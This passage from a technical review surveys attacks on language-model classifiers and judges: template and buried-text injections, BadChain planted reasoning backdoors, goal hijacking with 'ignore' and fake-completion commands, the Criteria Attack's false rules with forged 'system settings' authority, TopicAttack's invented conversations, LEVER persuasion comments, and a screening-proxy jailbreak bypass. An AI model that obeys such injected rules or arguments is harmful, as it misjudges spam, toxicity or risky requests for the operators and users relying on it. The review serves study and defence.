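| Fake claim | 78% / 10% | 83% / 80% | 100% / 20% |
| Template | 100% / 98% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 90% |
| Needle in a haystack | 94% / 49% | 50% / 19% | 100% / 100% |

The DeepSeek results better indicate what an attacker could do without any queries. He et al. tried many settings on Llama and reported the best, which a real attacker with no access couldn't have done. They then used the same settings on DeepSeek. The template attack worked almost as well there as on Llama, while fake claims about toxic comments nearly stopped working. Even on Llama, though, the template attack sometimes depended on guessing good markers and label names. For illicit advertising, its success ranged from 18% to 100% depending on which were used.

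The 100% for buried film reviews means less than it seems to, because "positive" is a reasonable answer for a text made up of sixteen favourable reviews and one hostile one. One toxic passage, however, is enough to make a post toxic.

### Poisoned examples with a planted step

Attackers who can edit the operator's examples can also change the model's written reasoning. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked models whose example questions came with worked solutions. In some of the examples, they added a trigger, such as an odd phrase, to the question, inserted an extra step at the end of the otherwise correct solution, and changed the answer to match. In arithmetic, the extra step multiplied the result by 2.1. For true/false questions, the altered examples reversed the correct answer. The model then solved ordinary questions normally but copied the extra step whenever the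 trigger appeared.

Averaged over six sets of questions, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on GPT-4 and 77–87% on three weaker models. When Xiang and colleagues changed the answers in the examples but left out the extra step, success never exceeded 18.3%. The attack on GPT-4 apparently depended on a reason that connected the trigger to the wrong answer. GPT-4's greater skill at following worked solutions may explain why it was the most vulnerable of the four.

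This attack requires far more access than the others. The attacker must control the prompt, for instance by selling ready-made prompts or intercepting them on their way to the model, and must also get the trigger into the question. A spammer who can write only the email cannot do this. In *ShadowCoT*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) plant a similar backdoor in the model itself and report 94.4% success, but the attacker must be able to fine-tune the model.

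### Misreading and misreasoning

A classifier can choose the wrong label by misreading the input, even if its reasoning is sound, or by reasoning badly about an input it read correctly. Most of the classifiers in these experiments returned only a label, so their errors can't be traced directly, but the attacks still offer some evidence of the cause.

The template attack is the clearest case of misreading. The classifier correctly judges the harmless text at the end but mistakes it for the text the operator wanted judged. In the simplest form of the attack, the attacker even labels the harmful message correctly. He and colleagues also tried adding correctly labelled examples of each attack to the operator's prompt. This greatly reduced the success of fake claims on toxic comments and of buried text on all three tasks, but the template attack succeeded exactly as often as before. That would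 make sense if the model could already judge harmful text correctly.

BadChain also leaves most of the reasoning intact. Without the attack, GPT-4 answered 83% of the true/false questions correctly. With a trigger present, it gave the opposite of the correct answer about 80% of the time, which it could hardly have done without first working out the correct one. The extra step of reversing the answer was a reasonable inference from the examples in its prompt, which showed that questions with the trigger work differently.

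Skilful rewording can leave too little evidence in the text for the classifier to reason from. A scam reworded as a polite billing notice may contain nothing to show that the phone number belongs to a fraudster, and a careful person who saw only the text might also be fooled. Looking up the number would help far more than thinking harder about the wording.

Disguised maths and buried text are better candidates for bad reasoning, because the input still contains the evidence for the right label. GPT-5 recognised 98% of the medium-level maths problems. GPT-5-Nano missed 36% of them, but nearly all of those it missed contained the information it needed. He and colleagues suggest that a model facing buried text lets the volume of harmless material outweigh one toxic passage, but the model may instead have overlooked the passage. An experimenter could test this by asking the model to list any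 toxic passages before it gives a label. If it lists the passage and still answers "benign", it has weighed the evidence badly, and if it lists nothing, it has missed the evidence. Asking for the list might also prevent the error.

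## Replacing the task and replacing the decision criteria

A correct label depends on the facts of a case and on the operator's rule for judging them. Rewording an email, or burying it among harmless messages, changes which facts the model detects. An attacker can also leave the email unchanged and interfere with the rule, by giving the model either a different task or false criteria for the same task.

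### One email attacked in two ways

Suppose the sender of the bank email adds a line telling the model to forget about spam and print the word HAM. If the model follows that instruction, it is no longer checking for spam. This is goal hijacking, which *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) defines as input that makes a model with the goal $G$ carry out a different goal, $G'$, by following instructions in the input instead of the operator's. Here $G$ is deciding whether the email is spam, and $G'$ is printing HAM.

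Most research on injected text has dealt with attacks of this kind. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) divides prompt injection into goal hijacking and theft of the operator's hidden instructions. *SoK* (2026), which catalogues 131 varieties of injection, takes the attacker's request as fixed and sorts attacks by how the surrounding text gets the model to comply.

Now suppose the sender instead adds a passage stating that only emails with a generic greeting and an unrealistic offer count as spam. The passage then points out that this email greets the customer by name and offers nothing. A model that accepts the rule still checks for spam, and it applies the rule correctly, but it lets the email through. Liu and colleagues call this reasoning hijacking and set three conditions for it:

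1. The explicit task instruction stays the same.
2. No injected text directly commands a label or a change of task.
3. The final label differs from the one the model gives without the attack.

The condition about the task instruction separates the two attacks only if it means that the model keeps carrying out the instruction. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues test whether it does. If the condition means only that the instruction's text stays intact, it excludes nothing, because the attacker in these experiments can never edit the operator's text, and goal hijacking leaves that text intact too.

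The ban on commanded labels is also unclear in some cases. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of automatic grading, includes an injected announcement that the rubric has changed and any answer now earns full marks, which it treats separately from a direct command to award full marks. A grader that applied the new rubric would still be grading, but every answer would meet it, so the announcement has the same effect as the command.

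### How the Criteria Attack builds a false rule

Liu and colleagues' own reasoning hijack, the Criteria Attack, writes a new passage for each message. It uses a second language model as a helper:

1. The helper reads labelled examples and lists the criteria that support each label, such as urgent language for spam.
2. Software groups similar criteria together and keeps one from each group, which leaves 20 for each class.
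3. The helper checks the message against the criteria for its true class and picks out those it fails.
4. A template presents two of the failed criteria as the rule for belonging to that class. It then adds some reasoning, written as if by the classifier, which notes that the message fails the rule and concludes that the other label applies.

The attack depends on finding criteria that the message doesn't meet, which is easy even when the message is typical of its class. The 20 spam criteria include generic greetings, exaggerated promises, outdated dates, nonsensical phrases and suspicious links. The bank email has a suspicious link but no nonsensical phrases or outdated dates. Some criteria rarely occur together, such as convincing imitation of business mail and irregular spelling and formatting.

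If each of the 20 criteria held for 90% of spam emails, independently of the others, only 12% of spam emails would meet all 20, and 61% would fail at least two. If each held for 70%, over 99% would fail at least two. Real criteria aren't independent, so these numbers are only a guide.

Each criterion is useful because an email that meets it is more likely to be spam, but an email can be spam without meeting it. The attack presents the criteria as requirements. For example, spam often has a generic greeting, but the attack substitutes the false rule that *only* emails with a generic greeting are spam. Once the model accepts that rule, it follows that an email without the greeting is legitimate.

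In one example from Liu and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, describes a comment as highly offensive but labels it non-toxic because it falls outside the injected definition. The model interpreted the comment correctly and reasoned soundly from the definition, so its error was accepting the attacker's definition.

### Success rates beside goal hijacking

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 emails from the Enron collection, 1,000 Wikipedia comments and 2,000 IMDb film reviews, with equal numbers from each class. Five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters took turns as helper and victim. In the main comparison, Qwen3-30B helped to attack Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. These are the success rates without any defence:

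| Attack | Added tokens | Qwen3-4B: toxic / reviews / spam | Gemma-3-27B: toxic / reviews / spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 18 | 21% / 9% / 42% | 99% / 95% / 100% |
| Fake Completion | 23 | 5% / 0% / 1% | 39% / 51% / 99% |
| Combined | 29 | 55% / 14% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Topic Attack | 401 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 94% |
| Criteria Attack | 200 | 90% / 78% / 93% | 94% / 94% / 96% |

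All but the last of these attacks are goal hijacks. Ignore adds an instruction to disregard the earlier instructions and print a label. Fake Completion inserts a forged answer so that the original task looks finished, then adds a new command. Combined uses both methods.

The Combined attack can be stronger than the Criteria Attack on an undefended model. On Gemma, it changed every correct decision with a seventh of the text. False criteria are still a concern because the Criteria Attack is more consistent. Its success rate never fell below 78%, whereas Combined's ranged from 14% to 100%, and warnings in the operator's prompt weakened Combined far more than they weakened the Criteria Attack.

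Topic Attack did better than the Criteria Attack in five of the six comparisons. It comes from *TopicAttack* (2025), which hypothesizes that models resist injected commands partly because the commands arrive so abruptly. The attack adds a forged reply, followed by five invented exchanges between a user and an assistant. These start near the subject of the genuine text and gradually move towards the attacker's instruction, in one case from the land area of Jacksonville to an advertisement for Starbucks. A final reminder tells the model to follow only that instruction and to treat everything after it as data.

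On questions about a document, undefended GPT-4.1 followed the injected instruction in all 900 cases when an invented conversation accompanied it, compared with 29% when the instruction appeared on its own. The Combined attack reached 98%, so the invented conversation added little on this task. It helped more against agents that use software tools, where it succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-4.1 and no other attack exceeded 56%.

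*TopicAttack* also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. Attacks that drew more attention to the injected instruction, relative to the original one, succeeded more often, and TopicAttack drew the most. This fits the paper's explanation, but a model probably attends to any instruction it follows, so the measurement doesn't establish what caused the success.

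Liu and colleagues adapted Topic Attack to classification. In their examples, the invented user asks for labels on a series of harmless messages. A model that answers "not spam" may be labelling the last of these correctly, as in He and colleagues' template attack. It is still doing the same kind of task, but on a different text, which is a milder form of goal hijacking than printing a word on command.

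### Attacks on legitimate mail

The success rates cover changes in both directions. Half of the emails were legitimate, and for those the attacker wanted the answer SPAM. The results for this half are easier to dispute, because a legitimate email that ends with a strange block of rules does look suspicious, and a filter may be right to flag it.

As a control, Liu and colleagues added 201 tokens of meaningless filler to the emails, and Gemma changed 31% of its correct decisions. Doubling the filler made no difference. They reasonably conclude that length alone can't explain the Criteria Attack's 96% success rate. But 31% is high for meaningless text. The filler may have made legitimate emails look like spam, since nonsensical phrases are on their list of spam criteria.

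Liu and colleagues don't give separate rates for the two classes, but the overall rate puts a lower bound on the rate for spam. If Gemma's correct decisions were split evenly between spam and legitimate mail, and the attack changed every decision on legitimate mail, an overall rate of 96.1% would still require about 92% of the spam to get through. The main result therefore holds despite the objection. An overall rate below 50%, however, could come entirely from legitimate mail.

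The attacker doesn't need real labelled examples either. Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-30B to generate 1,000 emails, half of them spam, and drew all the criteria from those. The resulting attack on Gemma succeeded on 97.9% of the Enron emails, slightly more than the 96.1% with real examples. Language models evidently share enough knowledge about spam that criteria drawn from one model's emails can work against another model.

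### What each part of the passage contributes

Liu and colleagues also tried versions of the attack with parts changed or removed:

| Added text | Qwen3-4B: toxic / reviews / spam | Gemma-3-27B: toxic / reviews / spam |
|---|---|---|
| Two failed criteria, with reasoning | 90% / 78% / 93% | 94% / 94% / 96% |
| One failed criterion, with reasoning | 87% / 91% / 90% | 92% / 93% / 96% |
| Two unchecked criteria, with reasoning | 69% / 42% / 90% | 71% / 76% / 90% |
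| Two failed criteria, without reasoning | 62% / 35% / 59% | 55% / 58% / 46% |

A single criterion works about as well as two, and much better when Qwen3-4B classifies film reviews. Perhaps a second criterion makes the model more likely to detect that the review meets the rule.

The unchecked criteria come from the same list for the true class, so they are relevant to the task. They differ only in that nobody has confirmed that the message fails them. Skipping this check weakens the attack by 3 to 6 percentage points on spam, but by 36 for Qwen3-4B on reviews. This is probably because most spam fails most of the varied spam criteria anyway, while a negative review usually does express disappointment or criticise the plot. The reasoning in the passage is then plainly false, and the model often rejects it. If so, these models check the text against the rule without checking that the rule came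 from the operator.

Removing the reasoning does the most damage on every task, but it also removes several other things, including a request to think step by step and markers that imitate an instruction and the model's private thoughts. Although the method forbids commanding a label, the full passage ends by asserting the wrong label and adding, in the classifier's voice, that the reasoning needs to arrive there.

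To see whether this assertion drives the attack, Liu and colleagues removed it together with the markers. Success against Gemma on spam fell only from 96.1% to 92.3%, so the attack works without an explicit label. However, the label still follows in one step, because the shortened passage states that all emails outside the rule are legitimate and that this email fails the rule. The passage satisfies the ban on commanded labels, but it still contains an instruction to reason step by step and a forged claim of authority, namely that the rule comes from "system settings".

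The shortened passage reached 92% on a task where the bare rule reached 46%. Neither states which label this email should get, so the difference must come from the request to reason, the claim about system settings, the remark that this email fails a criterion, or some combination of these.

Liu and colleagues' passage may work because it forges authority. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), researchers used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to sort security logs. Direct orders to ignore the instructions never got a malicious log past the model, but fake messages from a security administrator did so 68% of the time. Liu and colleagues could easily test this explanation by removing the claim about system settings from their passage, but they haven't yet.

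A criterion stated without explanation can have little effect on a model's verdict, even when it comes from the operator. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion in the grading rubric for 1,000 medical conversations. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Some of the reversed rubrics may have been faulty, since a small model wrote them, and a reversed medical criterion will often be absurd. The result is still evidence against the idea that models apply whatever criterion they read. The Criteria Attack is probably much more effective because it uses a believable criterion and shows how it applies to the case.

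Someone with access to the operator's rubric, which a spammer doesn't have, can be subtler. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) studies natural-looking rubric edits that shift a judge's preferences in areas the operator hasn't checked. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), these edits lowered accuracy in those areas by up to 27.9% without lowering the operator's benchmark scores.

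### Following the format while misjudging the email

If a reasoning hijack leaves the task in place, a model under attack should still obey the operator's other instructions. Liu and colleagues tested this on Gemma by adding one extra instruction at a time to the spam prompt and counting how often the model followed it:

| Extra instruction | No attack | Criteria Attack | Six goal hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|
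| Begin and end with set phrases | 100% | 98% | 32–49% |
| Report any details about the sender | 69% | 76% | 0–11% |
| Answer with 1 or 0 | 100% | 98% | 9–49% |
| Answer in JSON, a structured data format | 100% | 98% | 24–49% |

The Criteria Attack had almost no effect on whether models followed these instructions. Models that the attack manipulated were clearly still processing the operator's prompt and producing the kind of answer it asked for, which would make the attack hard to notice from the output alone.

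The contrast with goal hijacking depends partly on how the commands are worded, though. Most of them tell the model to print an exact phrase, and a model that does so can't also supply a greeting or valid JSON. A command to put "false" in the usual spam field would leave the format intact. The test therefore shows only that these particular commands disrupt the output.

The extra instructions also concern format, while the attack targets the standard of judgement. In the toxicity task, the operator's prompt defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful, offensive, hateful, threatening or likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Although the injected rule contradicts this definition, the attack changed 90% of Qwen3-4B's correct decisions and 94% of Gemma's. An operator who writes a definition surely intends the model to use it, so Liu and colleagues' claim that the attack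 preserves the operator's intent is accurate for the type of task and the form of the answer, but not for the definition.

More recent models also have trouble with attacks that stay close to the task. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, compared two sorts of command hidden in documents. Some asked for something unrelated, such as sending the user to a phishing site. Others asked for a wrong answer that resembled the right one, such as naming only one of the two hormones that a gland produces. The tasks were question answering, summarising and code completion, and the attacker had three attempts at each item:

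| Model | Unrelated request | Similar but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% |

Human reviewers confirmed 91% of the wrong answers they sampled as wrong, so harmless rephrasings can't explain the gap. But many of the unrelated requests were also more obviously malicious, so distance from the task may not be the whole explanation. In Sultana and colleagues' classification experiments, GPT-4o almost always resisted the injected commands, even though HAM is an ordinary answer for a spam filter. These attacks are still commands, so they don't replicate the Criteria Attack, but they do suggest that training a model to reject requests that abandon the task leaves the model vulnerable to requests that only distort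 the task.

### Accuracy and vulnerability

In Liu and colleagues' data, the Criteria Attack tended to work better on victims that were more accurate without it. Across five victims and three tasks, the correlation between accuracy and attack success was $r = 0.616$ ($p = 0.014$). Accuracy was associated with about 38% of the variation in attack success ($r^2 \approx 0.38$).

Their explanation is that models do well on easy tasks by relying on surface cues instead of careful analysis, so an attacker only has to replace one shortcut with another. This is possible, but at least three other explanations fit the same correlation.

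More accurate models may be better at following the rules in their prompts, including false ones. That would also fit GPT-4's vulnerability to the steps that Xiang and colleagues planted.

The correlation could also come from how the success rate is calculated, since it counts only decisions that were correct before the attack. A classifier that calls nearly every comment toxic would have about 50% accuracy, and almost all its correct answers would be on toxic comments, where an attacker has to overcome its bias. A balanced classifier would be more accurate but lack this protection, so it would look more vulnerable even if both reasoned in the same way.

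The 15 data points aren't independent, since each model appears three times and each task five times. If one task is both easy and vulnerable to attack, it can produce much of the correlation by itself. Comparing easy and hard messages within one task, for one model, would be a better test of the shortcut theory.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested six typed decision models with outside comments that argued for a wrong answer without stating a false rule. Jev was the most accurate, with 220 of 300 decisions correct. On items that Jev and another model both answered correctly, the comments changed 15–31% of Jev's decisions and 47–67% of the other models'. Within kev, a family of open decision models, the largest version got 206 decisions right and the smallest 161. The attack succeeded 47% of the time against the largest and 62% against the smallest. Greater accuracy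 therefore doesn't generally make a classifier more vulnerable.

### Beyond small open models

All five of Liu and colleagues' victims were small open models from 2025. For each victim, at least one combination of task and helper pushed the attack's success rate above 80%, but gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, was unusually resistant on toxic comments, as was Qwen3-30B on film reviews. Liu and colleagues caution that changes in training could alter these results substantially. There seems to be no direct replication on a leading commercial model, so the 94–96% success rate on Gemma shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current systems.

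The closest later evidence concerns Jev, which resists ordinary commands well. *FlipJev* (2026) tried common injections in emails, and none changed a correct decision. In *Decision Hijacking* (2026), injected commands shifted Jev's probabilities but rarely changed its choice. Wang and colleagues put the success rate in that study at 1.8%.

False rules appear to be more effective. In *Jev as a judge*, Frichette and Al-Kassar (2026) showed that a counterfeit classification policy can steer Jev's decisions and bypass a check on risky tool use in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI agents. A counterfeit policy combines a new criterion with a claim of authority, much as the Criteria Attack does by appealing to system settings, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the criterion either. It does show that such an attack can work on a model that writes no reasoning. In Wang and colleagues'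 experiments, the most effective kind of comment reinterpreted the operator's criterion without stating a false rule.

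## Arguing for a wrong label without adding facts

A comment can change a decision without stating a false rule or giving a command. Suppose a help desk's classifier decides whether each ticket reports a fault that is stopping work. A customer writes that the office printer jammed twice this week but is printing again, and that a report has to go out on Friday. The correct answer is no. Someone then comments that two jams in a week are the sign of a failing printer. The comment reports no new event and doesn't ask for a particular answer, but it makes "yes" look more reasonable.

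Framing effects, in which rewording a choice changes the decision, occur in language models too. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. The models chose one particular option in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble, with outcomes worded as lives saved or lives lost. Letting them look up extra information brought the gap in choices between the two wordings within 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 comparisons. However, the paper also cites a finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to such wording.

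Both experiments reworded the problem itself, which an outside commenter can't do. Wang and colleagues built an attack, LEVER, that only adds comments, which use the facts already in the record to argue for a wrong answer. These comments may not count as framing, because they are plainly persuasive and *Framing Matters* (2026) criticises earlier work for conflating framing with persuasion. A model can also be right to change its answer because of an argument that adds no facts, just as a hint can help a student solve a maths problem without adding anything to the problem. Wang and colleagues therefore count only cases where the model started with the correct answer and gave it up.

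### Four ways to attack an argument

In argumentation theory, an argument draws a conclusion from premises by some inference. A critic can deny a premise, dispute the inference or make a case for a different conclusion. If the argument is about what to do, the critic can also question the goal it serves. Wang and colleagues turned these into four "levers". Denying a premise would contradict the record, so their version only reinterprets it. The comments below are invented for the printer ticket:

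| Lever | What it changes | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | How to read a fact | Two jams in one week are the sign of a failing printer. |
| Inference | What follows from the facts | With a deadline on Friday, nobody can plan around a printer that jams. |
| Criterion | How the question's test applies | "Stopping work" should include putting a deadline at risk. |
| Alternative | Which answer looks better supported | "Yes" suits this ticket better than "no", since people rarely report a printer that works. |

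A filter that looks for commands would find nothing here, and a fact-checker would have little to check.

### A writer, a verifier and a search

LEVER uses one small open model, Gemma 4 12B, both to write the comments and, under a separate prompt, to check them. The attack proceeds in rounds:

1. The search picks a lever and a starting point, which is either the bare record or the record with some earlier comments attached.
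2. The writer drafts four comments using that lever. It receives the correct answer, so that it knows which direction is wrong, and feedback on how earlier comments affected the target.
3. The verifier rejects any comment that states a new fact about the case, contradicts the record, changes the question, commands an answer or claims authority.
4. The target answers the question again with each surviving comment attached.
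5. If an answer is wrong by a clear margin, the search stops and removes every comment that the result doesn't need. For a yes/no question, the probability has to pass 0.5 by at least 0.1.

A writer told only to argue for the wrong answer soon invents facts, because new facts are the easiest way to change a decision. The verifier is there to catch them. It receives neither the correct answer nor the target's probabilities, so it can't favour comments because they work. Some bias remains, because a comment that adds a new fact the verifier misses is more likely to change the decision, and the search keeps comments that do. Successful comments should therefore contain more violations than the verifier's overall error rate would suggest.

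The probabilities let the search build on partial progress. For each pair of a starting point and a lever, it computes

$$\text{priority} = P + G - 0.05\,E + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+N)}{1+n}}$$

and takes the pair with the highest value. $P$ measures how close the target already is to a wrong decision, on a scale comparable across question types. $G$ is the lever's average gain so far. The search subtracts a little for each of the $E$ times it has already extended that starting point, and the square root gives a bonus to levers that it has used rarely ($n$ times out of $N$).

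### Results on Jev

Wang and colleagues attacked 216 items that Jev had answered correctly. LEVER changed 75 of the decisions (34.7%), taking an average of 14 queries per success. An independent check by gpt-6.1-sol found no new facts or other violations in 65 of the 75, for a confirmed success rate of 30.1%. Before this check, the rate would have been 44.9% if it had included changes too small to clear the margin.

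For comparison, they tested two notes from an early version of JevAdvBench, Hu and colleagues' benchmark. One note is neutral. In the other, an observer offers a wrong answer as a personal view, without giving reasons. They tried each note once per item.

| Task | Neutral note | Bare opinion | LEVER | LEVER, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0% | 0% | 22.0% | 17.6% |
| MuSR (long narratives) | 2.9% | 50.0% | 65.7% | 59.7% |
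| SST-5 (rating film reviews) | 1.8% | 5.3% | 19.0% | 15.5% |
| All | 1.4% | 17.1% | 34.7% | 30.1% |

LEVER's effect is repeatable. When Wang and colleagues sent the 75 successful inputs five more times, 72 produced a wrong answer every time. For 71 of the 75, Jev also answered the original record correctly in at least four of five repeats. In the human audit, two annotators reviewed 30 LEVER successes. They never both flagged a new fact in the same one, and at least one of them flagged some violation in 3 (10%), close to the 13% that failed the model's check. On a test set of 30 comments, the checking models caught all 20 with violations and wrongly rejected 3 of the 10 without.

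LEVER's lead over earlier attacks is smaller than Wang and colleagues suggest. Excluding successes that added new facts, they call it 2.8 times as effective as the strongest earlier attack, because they compare its 30.1% with the 10.9% for Xu and colleagues' method. But the bare opinion changed 17.1% of decisions, and the annotators found no violation in any of the 30 successes they reviewed. LEVER is about 1.8 times as effective as the bare opinion.

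A stranger's unexplained opinion changed half of Jev's correct answers about MuSR's long stories, so LEVER's 59.7% there may owe more to suggestion than to its arguments. BoolQ is better evidence that the arguments matter, because the opinion changed no answers there and LEVER changed 17.6% with confirmed comments. But LEVER could try many comments per item, so part of its advantage on BoolQ may come from repeated attempts.

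LEVER changed 47–67% of correct decisions on the five other decision models. Four of these models could process MuSR's stories in full, and MuSR was again the weakest task for three of them.

### What the levers contribute

Wang and colleagues reran the attack with parts removed on 59 items. The full version changed 21, 24 and 22 decisions in three runs. When they replaced the four levers with a single instruction to write whatever seemed most likely to work, the attack changed 5 decisions.

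Much of that drop comes from the verifier, which rejected every opening comment on 31 of the 59 items because the writer, without a lever to follow, kept adding facts. All 5 successes came from the other 28 items, a rate of 18%, compared with 36% for the first full run on all 59. The levers seem to help both by keeping the writer to the facts in the record and by producing better arguments. They also did better in a test without the verifier, producing 21 successes that passed the independent check, compared with 7 for a search that asked for plausible background instead.

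The elaborate search matters much less. The attack also changed 21 decisions when levers were chosen at random, and 19 when the writer received no feedback. Replacing Gemma with gpt-6-luna, a better writer, raised the confirmed success rate on these items from 34% to 58%, so the headline 30.1% is a poor guide to what a well-equipped attacker could do.

### Does reframing the criterion edit the question?

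Criterion comments were the most effective. On average they moved Jev's answer two to four times as far as comments using any other lever, and they accounted for 62% of the successes that needed only one comment. This is probably because many criteria are vague. In the printer example, "stopping work" is more open to argument than "jammed twice".

One possible objection is that these comments edit the question, which LEVER's rules forbid. Wang and colleagues answer that the question's wording stays the same, that the verifier rejects any comment claiming to replace it, and that the attack works without this lever. Successes fell from 20 to 15 without it, but that drop could easily be due to chance ($p \approx 0.30$).

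However, it can be hard to distinguish interpreting a question from changing it. Some MuSR stories ask where a character would look for an object, which depends on what the character knows. One successful comment proposes basing the search on where the phone ended up, which changes the question while leaving its wording in place. Jev's new answer is still wrong, because the operator asked where the character would look and a stranger has no authority to change that. If anything, the comment belongs with the false rules of the Criteria Attack.

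### Opinions and arguments after a search

The current version of JevAdvBench lets the attacker search for a persuasive opinion as well. A language model proposes 24 versions at a time, for up to 96 queries to Jev, and learns from the results. Hu and colleagues report these success rates on questions that Jev had answered correctly:

| Added or changed text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | 9.1% |
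| A third party's wish or belief | 57.5% |
| A flawed argument | 77.2% |
| A direct command | 92.0% |

One question asks what a complete reply must state when a bank customer wants to know how many virtual cards they can create per day. The correct answer is the daily limit. After reading an argument that the number depends on the customer's money, Jev chose the account balance instead, with a confidence of at least 0.96. Jev also changed its answer after reading the opinion that everyone had already settled on the balance, but its confidence stayed below 0.5.

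The 77.2% isn't comparable with LEVER's 34.7%, because Hu and colleagues allowed misleading claims as long as they didn't change the correct answer, didn't label the text as external, and used different questions. Excluding the few arguments that contained command-like phrases raised the 77.2% only to 77.6%. The 92.0% for commands seems to contradict the earlier finding that injected commands rarely steer Jev. The search probably explains part of the difference. The commands themselves may also contribute, since the printed example announces that the criteria have changed, much like a counterfeit policy, rather than simply ordering an answer.

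The arguments also worked on models they weren't written for, changing 55–96% of the correct decisions of eight open decision models without any further search. Hu and colleagues then tried one on Agentgateway, an open-source proxy that can use Jev to screen messages to a chatbot. The proxy rejects a message that scores 2 or more out of 3 for jailbreaking, an attempt to talk a chatbot out of its rules. A known jailbreak scored 2.5. With an added argument that it only asked for a certain answer format, it scored below 1.9 and passed in all three trials. They had picked this variant beforehand, so the test proves that such a bypass exists but doesn't show how common it is.

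### Moderators and judges under pushback

Language models that write text can be argued out of correct labels too. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, had models label social-media posts as hateful or normal and then showed them a forged objection from a human reviewer, always in favour of the wrong label. Some objections simply disagreed. Others proposed a stricter or looser criterion for hate, explained why this particular post deserved the other label, or did both. These are the accuracies on one of their two datasets:

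| Model | No objection | Disagreement | New criterion | Explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 81% | 72% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 85% | 65% | 44% | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 52% | 39% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78% | 74% | 67% | 47% | 45% |

Disagreement had little effect on GPT-5.1 unless it came with reasons, much as with Jev on BoolQ. Gemini-2.5 was by far the most vulnerable to a new criterion, while Qwen and Gemma were more vulnerable to an explanation of the particular post. So although the criterion lever worked best on Jev, it may not work best on other models. The comparison is imperfect because linguists wrote the general criteria, while GPT-5.1 wrote a new explanation for each post.

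A model has better reason to defer to a reviewer than to an anonymous commenter, so these drops probably overstate what a commenter could achieve. They also don't show that, for these four models, getting an innocent post flagged was easier than getting a hateful one through. On the second dataset, the combined objection cut accuracy on normal posts by an average of 70% of its original value, but on hateful posts by only 23%. Llama-3.1-8B leaned the other way.

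*Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study, applied similar pressure to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google on 14 judging tasks, including toxicity and AI-text detection. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2–9% of verdicts. A single message claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed altered 32% of two-way verdicts, and ten rounds of it altered 25–71%, depending on the task.

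In the same study, other language models also argued with the judge for ten rounds, adapting to its replies. The study reports that 62–91% of verdicts changed, depending on the task, but its averages over time show about half of all verdicts unchanged at the tenth round. The 62–91% range may count a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded. Most judges in use today give one verdict and receive no reply, so the single-message result is more relevant to them.

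Under scripted pressure, 56–63% of verdict changes moved away from the correct label. A judge that starts out right 60% of the time and changes verdicts at random would produce about the same share, yet *Jagged Judges* treats the figure as a sign that pressure corrupts verdicts. The researchers had also selected difficult items. On an unselected sample from one dataset, the rate of change under scripted pressure fell by 5–13 percentage points, although the adaptive persuaders were just as effective. The best predictor of whether a verdict would change was how much the nine judges had disagreed about the item beforehand. That supports the idea that arguments work best when the correct label is open to dispute.

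### Rhetoric aimed at fact-checkers and graders

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, rewrote claims with 15 propaganda techniques, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and vague wording. Their main target was RoBERTa, a small language model they had trained to label claims true or false. When the attacker picked a technique at random, RoBERTa, given the relevant Wikipedia evidence, labelled as true 4–7% of the false claims it had previously labelled false. When the attacker could test every version and keep the most damaging, the figure was 43–76%.

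Vague wording worked best, succeeding 15% and 38% of the time on the two datasets. Attacks on someone's reputation and changes of subject never succeeded more than 4% of the time. One vague rewrite changed "50 days" to "approximately one and a half months", which would turn a false claim into a true one if the real figure were 45 days. Leite and colleagues kept only techniques that preserved the correct label in more than 80% of the cases they checked by hand, so some rewrites may no longer be clearly false. An attacker who chooses the best of 15 versions will tend to find these, so the 43–76% success rate is probably too high.

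In grading, persuasion had a much smaller effect. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added short appeals to incorrect maths solutions and asked 14 models to score them from 0 to 5. Some appeals flattered the grader or mentioned the writer's hard work. Others added claims of fact, such as that an expert had checked the solution or that the grader had approved similar work before. The largest average increase on any benchmark was 8%, when GPT-3.5's score rose from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o's scores never rose by more than 4.2%, and telling it that most people agreed with the solution lowered its scores on all six benchmarks. Hwang and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably harder to persuade, but their averages for each technique leave out the cases where it lowered scores.

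### When a rule settles the answer

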